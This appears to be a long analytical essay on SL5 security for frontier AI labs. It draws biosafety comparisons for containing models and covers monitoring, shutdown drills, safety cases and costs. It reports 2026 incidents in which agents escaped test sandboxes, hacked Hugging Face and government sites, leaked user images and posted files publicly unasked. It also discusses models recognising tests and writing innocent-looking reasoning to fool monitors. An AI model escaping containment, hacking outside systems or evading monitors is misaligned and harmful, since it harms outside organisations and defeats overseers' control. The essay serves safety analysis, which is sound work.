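Only people at the fifth level may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and at least two of them must be there at all times. This could become a burden at a large site, because hardware in AI data centres fails daily, sometimes hourly, as Guo and Tomlinson write in NIST's draft. The lab would need many technicians with its highest clearance, or enough colleagues with that clearance to escort the others.

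The lab rechecks staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. RAND's SL3 benchmark sets the interval at six months for people with sensitive access. Thiergart and colleagues rely more on monitoring staff between rechecks, from periodic criminal-record and account checks to intensive monitoring of those who use the most sensitive systems. In their draft, they say state laws might make such monitoring infeasible in California and Illinois.

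To monitor its machines, the lab also tests whether data can get out, measures what crosses each enclave's boundary and looks for messages hidden in normal traffic. Accelerators repeatedly prove that they are running approved code, and the lab stores the results in logs that reveal any later changes to the records. But the Foundation for American Innovation warns that monitoring methods from ordinary corporate networks may not work at the speeds inside an AI cluster. Frequent breakdowns make monitoring harder, because staff could attribute an alarm caused by sabotage to another faulty part.

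### Why 2028 or 2029, and why start now?

Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029. The date seems to be based on forecasts of when labs will automate their research. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI might be only a year or two from building its own successor. If those forecasts are wrong, SL5 may be needed earlier or later.

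The task force wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but doesn't ask them to operate at that level today. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the window as three to six months. A lab could only move that fast if the building, the chips and the vetted staff were already in place, so it would have to commit to them years before knowing whether it needed them.

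An ordinary data centre would be hard to convert. Builders would have to enclose and shield rooms full of working equipment, and the lab would have to replace accelerators that lacked the required features. Edouard Harris told TIME that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets that can't be retrofitted for the level of security that's required". Grunewald and Brass Gershovich make the milder claim that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper, and sometimes necessary. A lab could make some later work easier by leaving space for shielding and choosing a site with room for fences and guards.

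The schedule looks tight in any case. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, thinks that on the current path labs will probably automate their research before anyone reaches SL5.

### Can a lab train one model at several sites?

Each weight enclave must fit inside one facility, and enclaves may not connect directly to each other over a network. If a lab wants to move more data than the output limit allows, someone has to carry it on encrypted drives.

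This conflicts with how companies are starting to train large models. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links data centres in different places with dedicated optical fibre so they can train a model together in near real time. Companies do this because a single site runs short of power and cooling.

During training, the sites have to exchange gradients, the corrections to the weights. A full gradient contains one number for every weight, so it is about as big as the model. Under the 5 per cent limit that RAND gave as an example for SL4, sending one gradient would take about 20 years. Compressing the gradients would shorten the transfer, but a limit loose enough for compressed gradients might also let a thief take out compressed weights.

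Couriers could carry the drives between sites, but might manage only one exchange a day. Sites on a fast network could exchange gradients 8,640 times a day if each training step took ten seconds. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that reinforcement learning might work with a daily exchange, but they concede that training across sites may otherwise prove infeasible under their rule. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and separate sites can produce many attempts without communicating.

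They might relax the rule if encrypted long-distance links proved safe enough, but they doubt that even several encryption devices in a row could protect a link against the strongest states. Without such links, a lab has to do its whole training run at one very large site or accept a smaller run.

A site that only runs finished models avoids this problem. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for an SL5 site of this kind, with one-way data links and strictly separated parts. Engineers would verify the most critical components mathematically. RAND concludes that proven technology is enough to build such a site today. The drawbacks are fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This design would do little for a lab that changes its code and models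 every day, which is the kind of lab the SL5 Task Force has in mind.

### What only a government can supply

For several parts of the design, the draft gives a private version and mentions a government version that may be stronger.

| Function | What a company can do alone | What a government could add |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting staff | Disclosure forms, interviews and lawful private sources | Information sharing, contracts for classified work or new legal powers |
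| Approving the building | Its own security chief certifies it | Official accreditation |
| Encrypting links between sites | Two commercial devices that meet a federal standard | Devices certified by the National Security Agency for government and its contractors |
| Sourcing trusted chips | Lists of approved manufacturers | Access to the Trusted Foundry programme, for some components |

Staff vetting is probably the hardest government function for a company to replace. A foreign intelligence service can prepare a candidate with a clean public record, and a company can't search classified files for signs of this. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever suffice at SL5. They also question how much assurance there is when a company certifies its own site. The state would also be largely responsible for defence against missiles and drones.

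Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reach a similar view about protecting research ideas: some measures against the strongest states might need government support and years of preparation. But government involvement doesn't guarantee security. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich note that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems.

### What existing standards leave out

Companies already have many security standards to follow. The Foundation for American Innovation reviewed the most common ones, including several from NIST, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the auditing standard SOC 2, and applied them to a data centre where one company trains frontier models. Much of their content still applies, but the standards were written for other kinds of system, and the foundation found several gaps.

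Conventional defences inspect the traffic that enters and leaves a network. In a training cluster, most traffic passes between accelerators at very high speed, often over connections that have no point where a security device could inspect it.

During long training runs, the lab saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, so that training can resume after a failure. An attacker could steal or corrupt any of these copies, and existing standards don't protect them well enough.

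**The management system.** Servers contain a small, separate processor that lets administrators control them remotely. Guo and Tomlinson explain that it works independently of the operating system and can change how the machine starts up. An attacker who takes it over may be able to plant code that remains after the lab wipes the disks. The foundation warns that one such break-in can spread widely through a cluster.

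**Electromagnetic leaks.** Outside classified settings, data-centre standards rarely recommend enough protection.

NIST's draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, addresses part of this question. It builds on NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers and examines how AI data centres differ. It divides the computing environment into access, management, computing and storage zones and describes the threats to each. For example, an accelerator may still hold one customer's data in memory when the next customer starts work.

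The draft recommends that operators verify every request, keep detailed logs and require human approval for critical actions, but it doesn't grade defences by the strength of the attacker. It leaves the building, the perimeter, power and cooling systems, staff and most of the supply chain to a separate NIST effort. Its model data centre also has a gateway for customers' requests, which the SL5 design forbids. The draft is presented as groundwork for later guidelines, and public comments closed on 25 September 2026.

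So a lab could follow the NIST draft closely and still be far from SL5. The two efforts may eventually fit together, because Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard as a supplement to NIST's general catalogue of controls, SP 800-53. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends the same approach. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich want standards to advance in phases, starting with current best practice.

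### Could it work?

No private company is known to have reached SL5. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, described its own defences as insufficient against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. The SL5 team is now building mock data centres in coordination with frontier labs, according to a staff profile at MATS, a research programme. These might show whether people can work productively under such rules, but they can't show how a site would fare against a billion-dollar operation, because only a few governments could stage one as a test.

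The draft gives some support to the RAND experts who doubted that any system could seriously hinder such an operation. It relies on screening it calls insufficient, vetting it calls inherently limited, and accelerators that may not arrive in time, and an attacker needs only one of these weaknesses to get inside.

An attacker who gets inside still has to get the weights out, and the hardware limit on output may keep working after the guards and the software have failed. SL5 therefore has a better chance of stopping weight theft than any other threat. The limit does much less against sabotage or the theft of research ideas, and the current draft has no measures designed specifically for misaligned models.

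## What would high containment mean for the models themselves?

The SL5 draft deals mostly with theft and espionage, so we have to look elsewhere for ways to stop a model from escaping. Biologists have dealt with the risk of dangerous things escaping for much longer than AI companies have. They distinguish biosafety, which prevents accidents, from biosecurity, which prevents theft and deliberate misuse. Containment and security at an AI lab correspond roughly to these and overlap in the same way. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* points out that a biological lab that tracks its dangerous materials and limits access to them lowers the risk of both accidents and theft.

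### How biologists contain pathogens

US laboratories work from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a manual from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health. It describes four biosafety levels. Each level combines building design, safety equipment, working procedures and protective clothing, and includes the recommendations of the level below. The table is based on the University of Pennsylvania's *Biosafety Levels & Risk Assessment for IBC Members* (2026), a training course for biosafety committee members. A biosafety cabinet is a ventilated, partly or fully enclosed workbench, and an autoclave sterilises with steam.

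| Level | Typical agents | Equipment and practices | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood agents not known to make healthy adults ill | Lab coats and standard good practice | Doors, a bench and a sink |
| BSL-2 | Agents linked to human disease that pose a moderate hazard | Limited access; a cabinet for anything that might splash or create a spray | Self-closing doors; an autoclave available |
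| BSL-3 | Agents that may cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as tuberculosis | A cabinet for all work with live agents | Two sets of self-closing doors, sealed windows, air drawn inwards |
| BSL-4 | Airborne, often fatal agents with no vaccine or treatment | An air-supplied suit or sealed cabinet; a change of clothes on entry and a shower on exit | An airlock, a sealed inner shell and separate ventilation |

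The biosafety level depends on the work as well as the microbe. The lead researcher assesses the risk before each project starts, and a committee at the institution checks the assessment, as Oklahoma State University's *Risk Assessment* explains. They consider how easily the microbe infects people and spreads, how ill it makes them, where it came from and what the researchers plan to do with it. For example, a moderately dangerous microbe may need BSL-3 practices if the team grows a lot of it.

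A BSL-4 laboratory is usually a separate building or a completely isolated zone. Researchers wear suits with higher air pressure than the room, so air flows out through any tear. The room's own pressure is lower than that of its surroundings, so a leak in the wall lets air in. The lab filters the air that leaves and decontaminates all waste before removing it.

The pressure difference depends on fans, which can fail. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Policy Statement* (2023) therefore requires US labs that hold certain listed pathogens and toxins to test their ventilation under failure conditions. Labs have to show that no air escapes when a main fan stops or when the building switches to or from backup power. They do this before opening, every year, and after any major change, including reprogramming the building's control computer. They also check their alarms, door interlocks and decontamination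 systems. Federal inspectors have a checklist that covers the same points.

All this takes a large staff. *Biosecurity Challenges of the Global Expansion of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2012), a National Academies workshop record, includes Greg Smith's description of the Australian Animal Health Laboratory in Geelong. The lab had 15,000 square metres of lab space, including 100 square metres at BSL-4. It employed 60 full-time engineers and ten people for microbiological security. Australia's domestic intelligence service cleared everyone with security access, and staff practised every routine and emergency procedure in a separate training lab.

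The Geelong lab also planned for an animal virus escaping. Residents could not keep cattle, sheep or other cloven-hoofed animals within five kilometres of the lab, and its staff could not live on farms. An escaped virus would therefore have few animals nearby to infect.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An AI lab can't assess how dangerous a new model is before training it, because the model's abilities emerge during training. Biologists, by contrast, usually know roughly how dangerous a virus is before they take it out of the freezer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI had already been working with its Astra models when it determined on 7 August 2026 that they might have critical hacking abilities. It then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

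Biologists have a similar problem when they alter a virus or find a new one. Their rule is to handle relatives of known BSL-4 agents at BSL-4 until they know how the new agent spreads. An AI lab could likewise treat every new frontier model as maximally dangerous until tests showed otherwise. This seems sensible, but the lower levels would then apply only to older or weaker models, and the lab would do all its most important training under the strictest rules.

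It might be possible to control the training data instead. Euronews (2026) reports on a proposal to sort biological data into five levels, from everyday data that anyone may share to data on human viruses with enhanced traits. Restricting the top levels could keep some dangerous virology out of a model. This approach would do much less to limit hacking skills, since a model can learn many of them from ordinary code, and few customers would want a model that couldn't program.

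OpenAI has proposed measuring the model as it improves. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes its plan of 30 November, under which developers would show that their safeguards were good enough before passing agreed capability limits. One measure would be perplexity, or how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The plan comes closer than the other ideas to a set of biosafety levels for models. But perplexity is an average over a lot of text, and two models with the same score might differ greatly in their ability to attack a network. OpenAI would also use other evaluations.

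A model also has to exchange data to be useful. Biologists can release their findings from a BSL-4 lab while keeping the virus inside, but a model's useful output and the possible hazard both leave as data. A lab can't sterilise a program the model has written without destroying its value, so someone has to inspect it and may miss something. The problem is smaller during training, when the model has no customers to serve, so strict containment is more practical then.

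Copying makes containment harder. A virus needs a living host to copy itself, while a model needs suitable computers, which the lab supplies when it runs thousands of copies for training and testing. Labs carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If each run had an independent one in 100,000 chance of ending in an escape, the chance of at least one escape over 300,000 runs would be about 95 per cent.

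I think the most serious difference is that a model trying to finish a task may search its containment for a weak point, which a virus doesn't do. A BSL-4 lab can list the ways its fans might fail and test them once a year, because air behaves the same way every year. But an AI lab's test results go out of date when it trains a better model. AI executives told Axios that when a model gets past a safeguard, it often uses a technique that may never have occurred to a person.

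### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still considers the July break-in at Hugging Face the worst known case. Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Scoop* that hundreds of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) coordinated their work and hacked Hugging Face to do better on a cybersecurity test. According to figures in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, more than 30 hours passed between the agents' escape from the test environment and the breach of Hugging Face.

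Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into the systems of real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, to the list, and says that all three companies reported their incidents months later. On 16 September OpenAI published details of six earlier incidents of its own, the oldest from October 2025. In several of them, models had put files on the public internet without being told to.

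Later that month, an OpenAI model reached the live internet during training and asked a public chatbot questions. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. In the same period, the company and outside researchers disclosed that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack other sites, including some US government sites.

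On 26 September Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, and that the total might grow well beyond that. The number calls for caution because it comes from unnamed sources and includes failed attempts as well as successful ones. Some of the tests were also designed to provoke bad behaviour. Most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anyone outside the labs.

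The figure is also less surprising given how many tests the labs run. If they had run 500,000, a problem in 2 per cent of them would produce 10,000 incidents. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs in one experiment, but Anthropic had set tasks that the model couldn't complete any other way. A biologist would probably call most of these events near misses. A lab that recorded so many near misses with a BSL-4 virus would still have to ask whether its containment was good enough, because even a few real escapes could be serious.

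### What containment would require

A model in training should have **no live connection to the outside**, and OpenAI now agrees. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says this is the responsible approach given the current state of alignment (the effort to make a model act as its developers intend), monitoring and internet security. The company puts each model in a sandbox with few privileges, runs the sandbox on a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer separate from the real one, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. The Geelong lab used the same principle of a box within a box. After July, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone.

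**Least access** means that a model gets only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. OpenAI has reduced standing permissions and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Labs also need to separate agents from each other, because an attack by hundreds of coordinated agents is harder to stop than an attack by one. But the separation can be too strict. In April 2026, OpenAI agents that had difficulty sharing files with each other put the files on the public internet. A lab that closes an unsafe channel should give the agents a safe one if the task requires it.

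Someone then has to check that the barriers are set up as designed, because even a well-designed barrier doesn't work if an engineer configures it wrongly. A mistake in the network settings contributed to the September incident. **Independent checks of the configuration** would follow the BSL-4 pattern, taking place before the first run, at regular intervals and after every major change. An AI lab changes its software all the time, so it would need automatic checks as well as visits. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models attack the system continuously, which is a stricter test than the fans in a BSL-4 lab have to pass. But the company arranges these tests itself, and its own safety group reviews the results, overseen by a board committee. An independent check would need people who don't answer to the team that wants to start the run, and preferably some who don't work for the lab.

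A lab also needs **monitoring from outside the model's reach**. OpenAI's system works in stages:

1. Small programs called classifiers examine the model's internal activity at each token it produces.
2. If they find something suspicious, automated investigators read the model's reasoning and everything it did with its tools.
3. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the first sign of a concern.
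4. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

When OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through this system, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox. That would have left staff more than a day to stop them. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after the attack and knew what to look for. A future model might also act fast enough to do its damage before anybody had read the alert.

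A **tested shutdown procedure** makes the alert useful. BSL-4 labs have to show that air still flows the right way when a fan fails. An AI lab could similarly switch off its monitoring during a harmless exercise and check whether the run stopped or continued unmonitored. It could also hold a drill at night, when the people with authority to stop an expensive run are asleep. Stopping the lab's own machines doesn't stop anything that has already left them, so the procedure should include a way to warn other companies quickly.

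The last requirement is **incident reporting**. Under OpenAI's September framework, researchers report misbehaviour to senior safety and alignment staff, who decide whether to investigate. The company promises to tell the public even before it has finished investigating or fixed the problem, and acknowledges that there is no industry-wide standard for what developers should disclose. Biologists have more practice with incident reporting. Tradeline's *Latest BMBL Edition Offers Enhanced Guidelines for Biosafety Facilities* (2022) says that the current biosafety manual emphasises comprehensive procedures for reporting accidents and exposures. Near misses are plentiful at AI labs, and may be the most useful incidents to report because they reveal weak points before anyone gets hurt.

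### A safety case before training

Someone still has to decide whether these measures are good enough for a particular training run. One way to decide is to require a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. In a safety case, the lab has to explain, with evidence, why this sandbox will hold this model, whereas a checklist only records whether the lab has a sandbox.

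The idea isn't new in AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as deploy, and it counted training as part of development. OpenAI adopted a version of this on 28 September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a lab continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

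A case along these lines would rest on three claims: the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful, it couldn't get out if it did, and staff would notice and stop it in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises what OpenAI wants a lab to do about each.

For the first claim, the lab reviews its training tasks, by hand and with AI agents, to avoid rewarding a model for cheating. It penalises attempts to exploit the test environment. It also tracks whether the model can tell that it is being tested, and sets a threshold at which the run cannot go ahead. Without this check, good test results might only mean that the model behaves well when it recognises a test.

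For the second, the lab has partly trained versions of the model attack the sandbox and every service the model could access, including any stored copy of the web. This is a fairly good answer to the objection that the model's abilities emerge during training, since the test gets harder as the model improves. But it means asking a possibly dangerous model to find a way out, and OpenAI wants a safety analysis before anyone tries it.

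For the third, the lab monitors the run live and keeps records that nobody can alter. It also hides the model's written reasoning from the automated graders that assign its rewards. If the graders could see it, the model might learn to write reasoning that looked innocent, and the monitors would lose one of their best sources of information.

The three claims are not fully independent. A model that recognises tests could look well aligned in evaluations and also behave well whenever it suspected a monitor was watching. A good safety case would have to address that possibility openly instead of simply multiplying the odds that each safeguard fails.

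Several senior managers would then review the safety case, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from a Chinese technology site, lists the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist as the reviewers. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The lab should also be able to trace where it had used a misaligned model's output, for example in another model's training data, so that it could remove the effects.

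The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks this would be far better than current practice but would not be a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about listing risks and answering each one, presumably because a very capable model might find a risk that isn't on the list. He would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the vetoes aren't all held at one level of management. And he wants an escape attempt to count as an incident even if the safeguards stop it. I agree with that last point, because a lab that counts only successful escapes learns about a weak model's intentions too late.

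OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. Its November post requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. By then OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, but outsiders can't tell how good they are without seeing them. Everyone with a veto under the September guidelines works for the company that wants to train the model.

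### Should AI labs face the same rules as virologists?

Angela Rasmussen, a virologist, finds this arrangement hard to accept. *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026) retells the year's AI incidents as a satire in which viruses keep leaking from rival laboratories that continue to supervise themselves. She writes that institutions, local and federal authorities, and sometimes international bodies regulate her own field, and that virologists are not allowed to take catastrophic risks. She is particularly annoyed that people in AI say virologists can't be trusted to regulate themselves.

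The most dangerous biological research is regulated by law in the US. Labs that hold listed pathogens must contain them, and federal inspectors check that they do. The rules for other work are looser, and the biosafety manual is advisory, although some institutions treat it as binding. A stricter federal policy of 28 July 2026 on high-risk research requires federally funded institutions to have a review body, according to *Biosafety Risk Assessment*, a guide from the software vendor SciSure. Even so, a researcher who wants to work with Ebola needs approval from people who gain nothing from the experiment, while no comparable outsider has to approve a frontier training run.

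Defenders of the AI labs can reply that biological containment has failed too. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease reached farms in southern England from the Pirbright laboratory site, which had a licence to handle the virus. The Geelong lab set up its medical committee after what Smith called a "Newcastle incident", presumably one involving the poultry virus of that name. Some participants at the National Academies workshop said certain air filters were unreliable, and several said labs often lacked the evidence to assess a risk accurately. Others thought regulators found it easier to refuse than to understand, and that the rules were based more on fear than on real danger.

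Accidents under inspection show that regulation doesn't guarantee containment, but not that AI labs would do as well without it. A stronger version of this reply is that outside rules could be badly designed. Workshop participants pointed out that it is hard to write regulations or train inspectors when only a few facilities exist, and this is also true of frontier labs. One participant recommended that inspectors have laboratory experience, but most people with experience training frontier models work for the companies they would have to inspect.

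Neighbours can also limit what a biology lab does. By 2012 local opposition had stopped four completed laboratories, in Boston, Ontario and the Tokyo area, from working at BSL-4. Farmers kept foot-and-mouth virus out of the Geelong lab, although Australia had built it to diagnose the disease and make vaccines against it. Local consent would work less well for AI, because the people at risk can live anywhere. An Australian government agency had no say in how a company in San Francisco tested its agents, and a five-kilometre zone would not have protected the agency's website.

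## What would it cost?

No frontier lab is known to have published what it spends on security or containment, and there is no detailed public budget for an SL5 site. The available figures cover only parts of the cost, and their sources range from company disclosures to a guess in a conference talk.

A lab would have to spend money on building and equipping a secure site and on staff to guard and run it. The security controls would also use some of its computing capacity and slow its researchers, delaying new models. The spending would appear in the lab's accounts, but the lost work and sales would be harder to see.

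### Building the site

The best public figure for construction comes from Nevo's proposal for a national sprint towards SL5, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP). Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would need "tens of billions in funding", but doesn't break down the estimate, give the number of facilities, or say whether the sum includes the chips.

The chips matter because a large AI data centre costs billions of dollars even with ordinary security. A lab needs to know how much more SL5 would cost, but nobody seems to have published that figure. Nevo recommends that the US government first do a feasibility study with detailed construction requirements, then build small pilot sites that run finished models. The study would probably produce the first serious estimate of the extra cost.

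Until then, we can only test hypothetical prices for parts of the design. A site like Project Rainier has about 14,700 cabinets, so every extra $10,000 per shielded cabinet would add about $147 million. Even at a hypothetical $100,000 each, the cabinets would add about $1.5 billion. Shielding the halls, building separate enclaves and developing new chips would add further costs.

The industry is already spending far more than these sums. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. An SL5 programme of $30 billion would be about 4 per cent of that, and the builders would spread it over several years.

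Anthropic is smaller, but it could also pay. It had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and it raised a good deal more in November by selling shares to the public. But it needs much of this money for computing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* puts Anthropic's total spending commitments at about $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due within a year.

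### Comparable buildings

High-containment biology laboratories are one comparison. The Geelong animal-health laboratory cost A$200 million to build in 1985. By 2012, replacing it would have cost A$650–700 million, according to Greg Smith's talk at the National Academies workshop. That is roughly A$45,000 per square metre of lab space, although only a small part of the space was BSL-4.

Maintenance and running costs were $6.8 million a year, or about 1 per cent of the replacement cost. The figure probably leaves out some of the wages, because it comes to only about $113,000 for each of the lab's 60 engineers. The lab had also just spent $25 million on better controls and monitoring, and Smith expected changing standards to require more spending.

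These prices are a poor guide to the cost of securing an AI lab. A biology lab spends heavily on air handling and waste treatment, whereas an AI site has to shield and cool enormous numbers of chips, so its costs rise with computing power more than with floor area. The Geelong lab also had no competitor that could overtake it during a few months of building work.

The Geelong lab had to keep operating while builders refurbished it, which Smith said greatly increased the cost. A company that tried to shield a working data centre would have the same problem and would lose income whenever it shut part of the site. This supports IAPS's advice to design security in from the start.

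A classified cloud region, where a commercial company runs servers for intelligence agencies, is a closer comparison because it holds computers and its operator has to vet staff and control the hardware. But the price of a government cloud contract usually covers computing, software and support as well as security, so it wouldn't measure the cost of security alone. A lab also changes its code and models much more often than most users of such a service would.

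The SL5 design borrows construction rules for secure government rooms, so the price per square metre of those rooms should be a good guide to the cost of offices and meeting rooms. It would be much less useful for estimating the cost of a hall full of liquid-cooled machines that draws hundreds of megawatts.

### Guards, engineers and reviewers

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), so under RAND's 5 per cent rule for SL3, it would have about 265 security staff. If each cost $500,000 a year, which is only an assumption, they would cost about $133 million a year.

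An SL5 lab would need more people, though there is no public estimate of how many. Even 800 people at the same cost per person would come to $400 million. Anthropic's operating costs ran at about $70 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so wages alone are unlikely to stop a large lab from improving its security.

The right people may be much scarcer than the money to pay them. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic first moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. These counts come from the company and don't show how many people went to security.

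Moving these employees adds little to the wage bill, because Anthropic already employed them. Many came from the teams that train models and run them for customers, so the main loss is the work they no longer do there. That loss belongs under lost research speed, even though a company might describe it as a staffing decision.

### Losing computing capacity

Safeguards can use up computing capacity. Encrypting data as it moves between chips takes time. Classifiers that check every token, such as OpenAI's, need additional computing power. A lab can't use idle machines at one isolated site for work at another, so it may have to keep spare capacity at each.

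No frontier lab is known to have published how much of its capacity these controls use, but even a small percentage could be expensive. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus lists $8.95 billion of computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026, or 55 per cent of revenue. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) calls computing the company's biggest expense. Neither article gives a separate figure for security.

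These expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, in the nine months to September, according to Financial Express. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion for the nine months, so third-quarter expenses were about $9.8 billion, an annual rate of about $39 billion.

A hypothetical lab that spends $50 billion a year on computing would lose $2.5 billion worth of computing each year if security controls used up 5 per cent of its capacity. The annual loss would be $500 million at 1 per cent and $7.5 billion at 15 per cent.

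The real loss could be larger if customers want more computing than the lab can supply. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned about $1.73 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. At that ratio, $2.5 billion of capacity would support about $4.3 billion in sales. But a lab may be able to absorb the lost capacity by cutting its least valuable experiments, in which case $4.3 billion would be too high.

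### What might a month's delay cost?

The best public evidence for the fourth cost is the length of one delay. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) of a new frontier model by more than a month. According to its prospectus, the company did this to strengthen its safeguards against theft of weights and other intellectual property.

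On 30 November 2026, Amodei described what may be the same delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the work had moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The main reasons were the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment. Amodei could extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January. Neither he nor the press accounts of the prospectus give the cost of the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, but he gives no amounts.

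Anthropic's run rate, which is its current revenue scaled up to a full year, provides a rough illustration. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives it as over $47 billion in May 2026. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) puts it at over $65 billion by the end of July, so it was growing by roughly $7 billion a month.

If a one-month delay moved this growth back by a month, the run rate would be $7 billion lower at every later date, which would cost about $7 billion of revenue over a year. A six-week delay would cost about $10.5 billion.

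This probably overstates the cost of security, partly because sales don't stop growing when training stops. Anthropic can still sell its existing models, and its customers have been using them far more. The Indian Express reports that for every $100 a group of customers spent a year earlier, the same group would now be spending about $900.

The months after July show what growth might look like without a strong new model. The run rate grew by only about $3 billion a month, reaching $71 billion at the end of September. Zvi thinks Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's during that quarter, although he also mentions claims about seasonal demand. If a one-month delay means the run rate grows by $3 billion that month instead of $7 billion, the loss over the following year is about $4 billion.

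A delay could also reduce profit by less than it reduces revenue. Computing took about 58 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. If the company could save that share on the sales it lost, a $4 billion loss of revenue would reduce profit by about $1.7 billion. It probably couldn't save that much, because many of its computing contracts require payment whether or not it uses the machines. But it could use those machines for other customers or research during the delay.

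Anthropic is using these weeks of delay to improve alignment as well as security, so only part of the loss should count as a cost of security. Some of the security work might also have gone ahead alongside training, without adding any delay.

The cost could be higher, though. The run rate rose by $10 billion in October, after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in late September. If the next model has a similar effect, a month's delay would mean the run rate grows by $3 billion instead of $10 billion, which brings the loss back to about $7 billion. The loss could also continue into a second year if revenue is still growing, and customers who move to a rival may not return.

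According to NDTV, Anthropic warns its investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports a similar warning about safety measures in general. In Zvi's reading of the prospectus, the business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

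Investors didn't seem alarmed by the delay itself. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's announcement. We can't tell how much of the rise was related to the delay, and the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Investors also knew that the company was unusual, because Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains on its cover that it must balance their financial interests against its public mission. Still, the rise suggests that investors didn't see a six-week delay as a disaster.

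### Is lost speed the main cost?

AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows the safety practices of AI companies, argues that SL5 would be very costly "especially because it would slow development". It describes this as an impression from conversations with security people, without details of the costs. No one has published a measurement of how much SL5 would slow a frontier lab.

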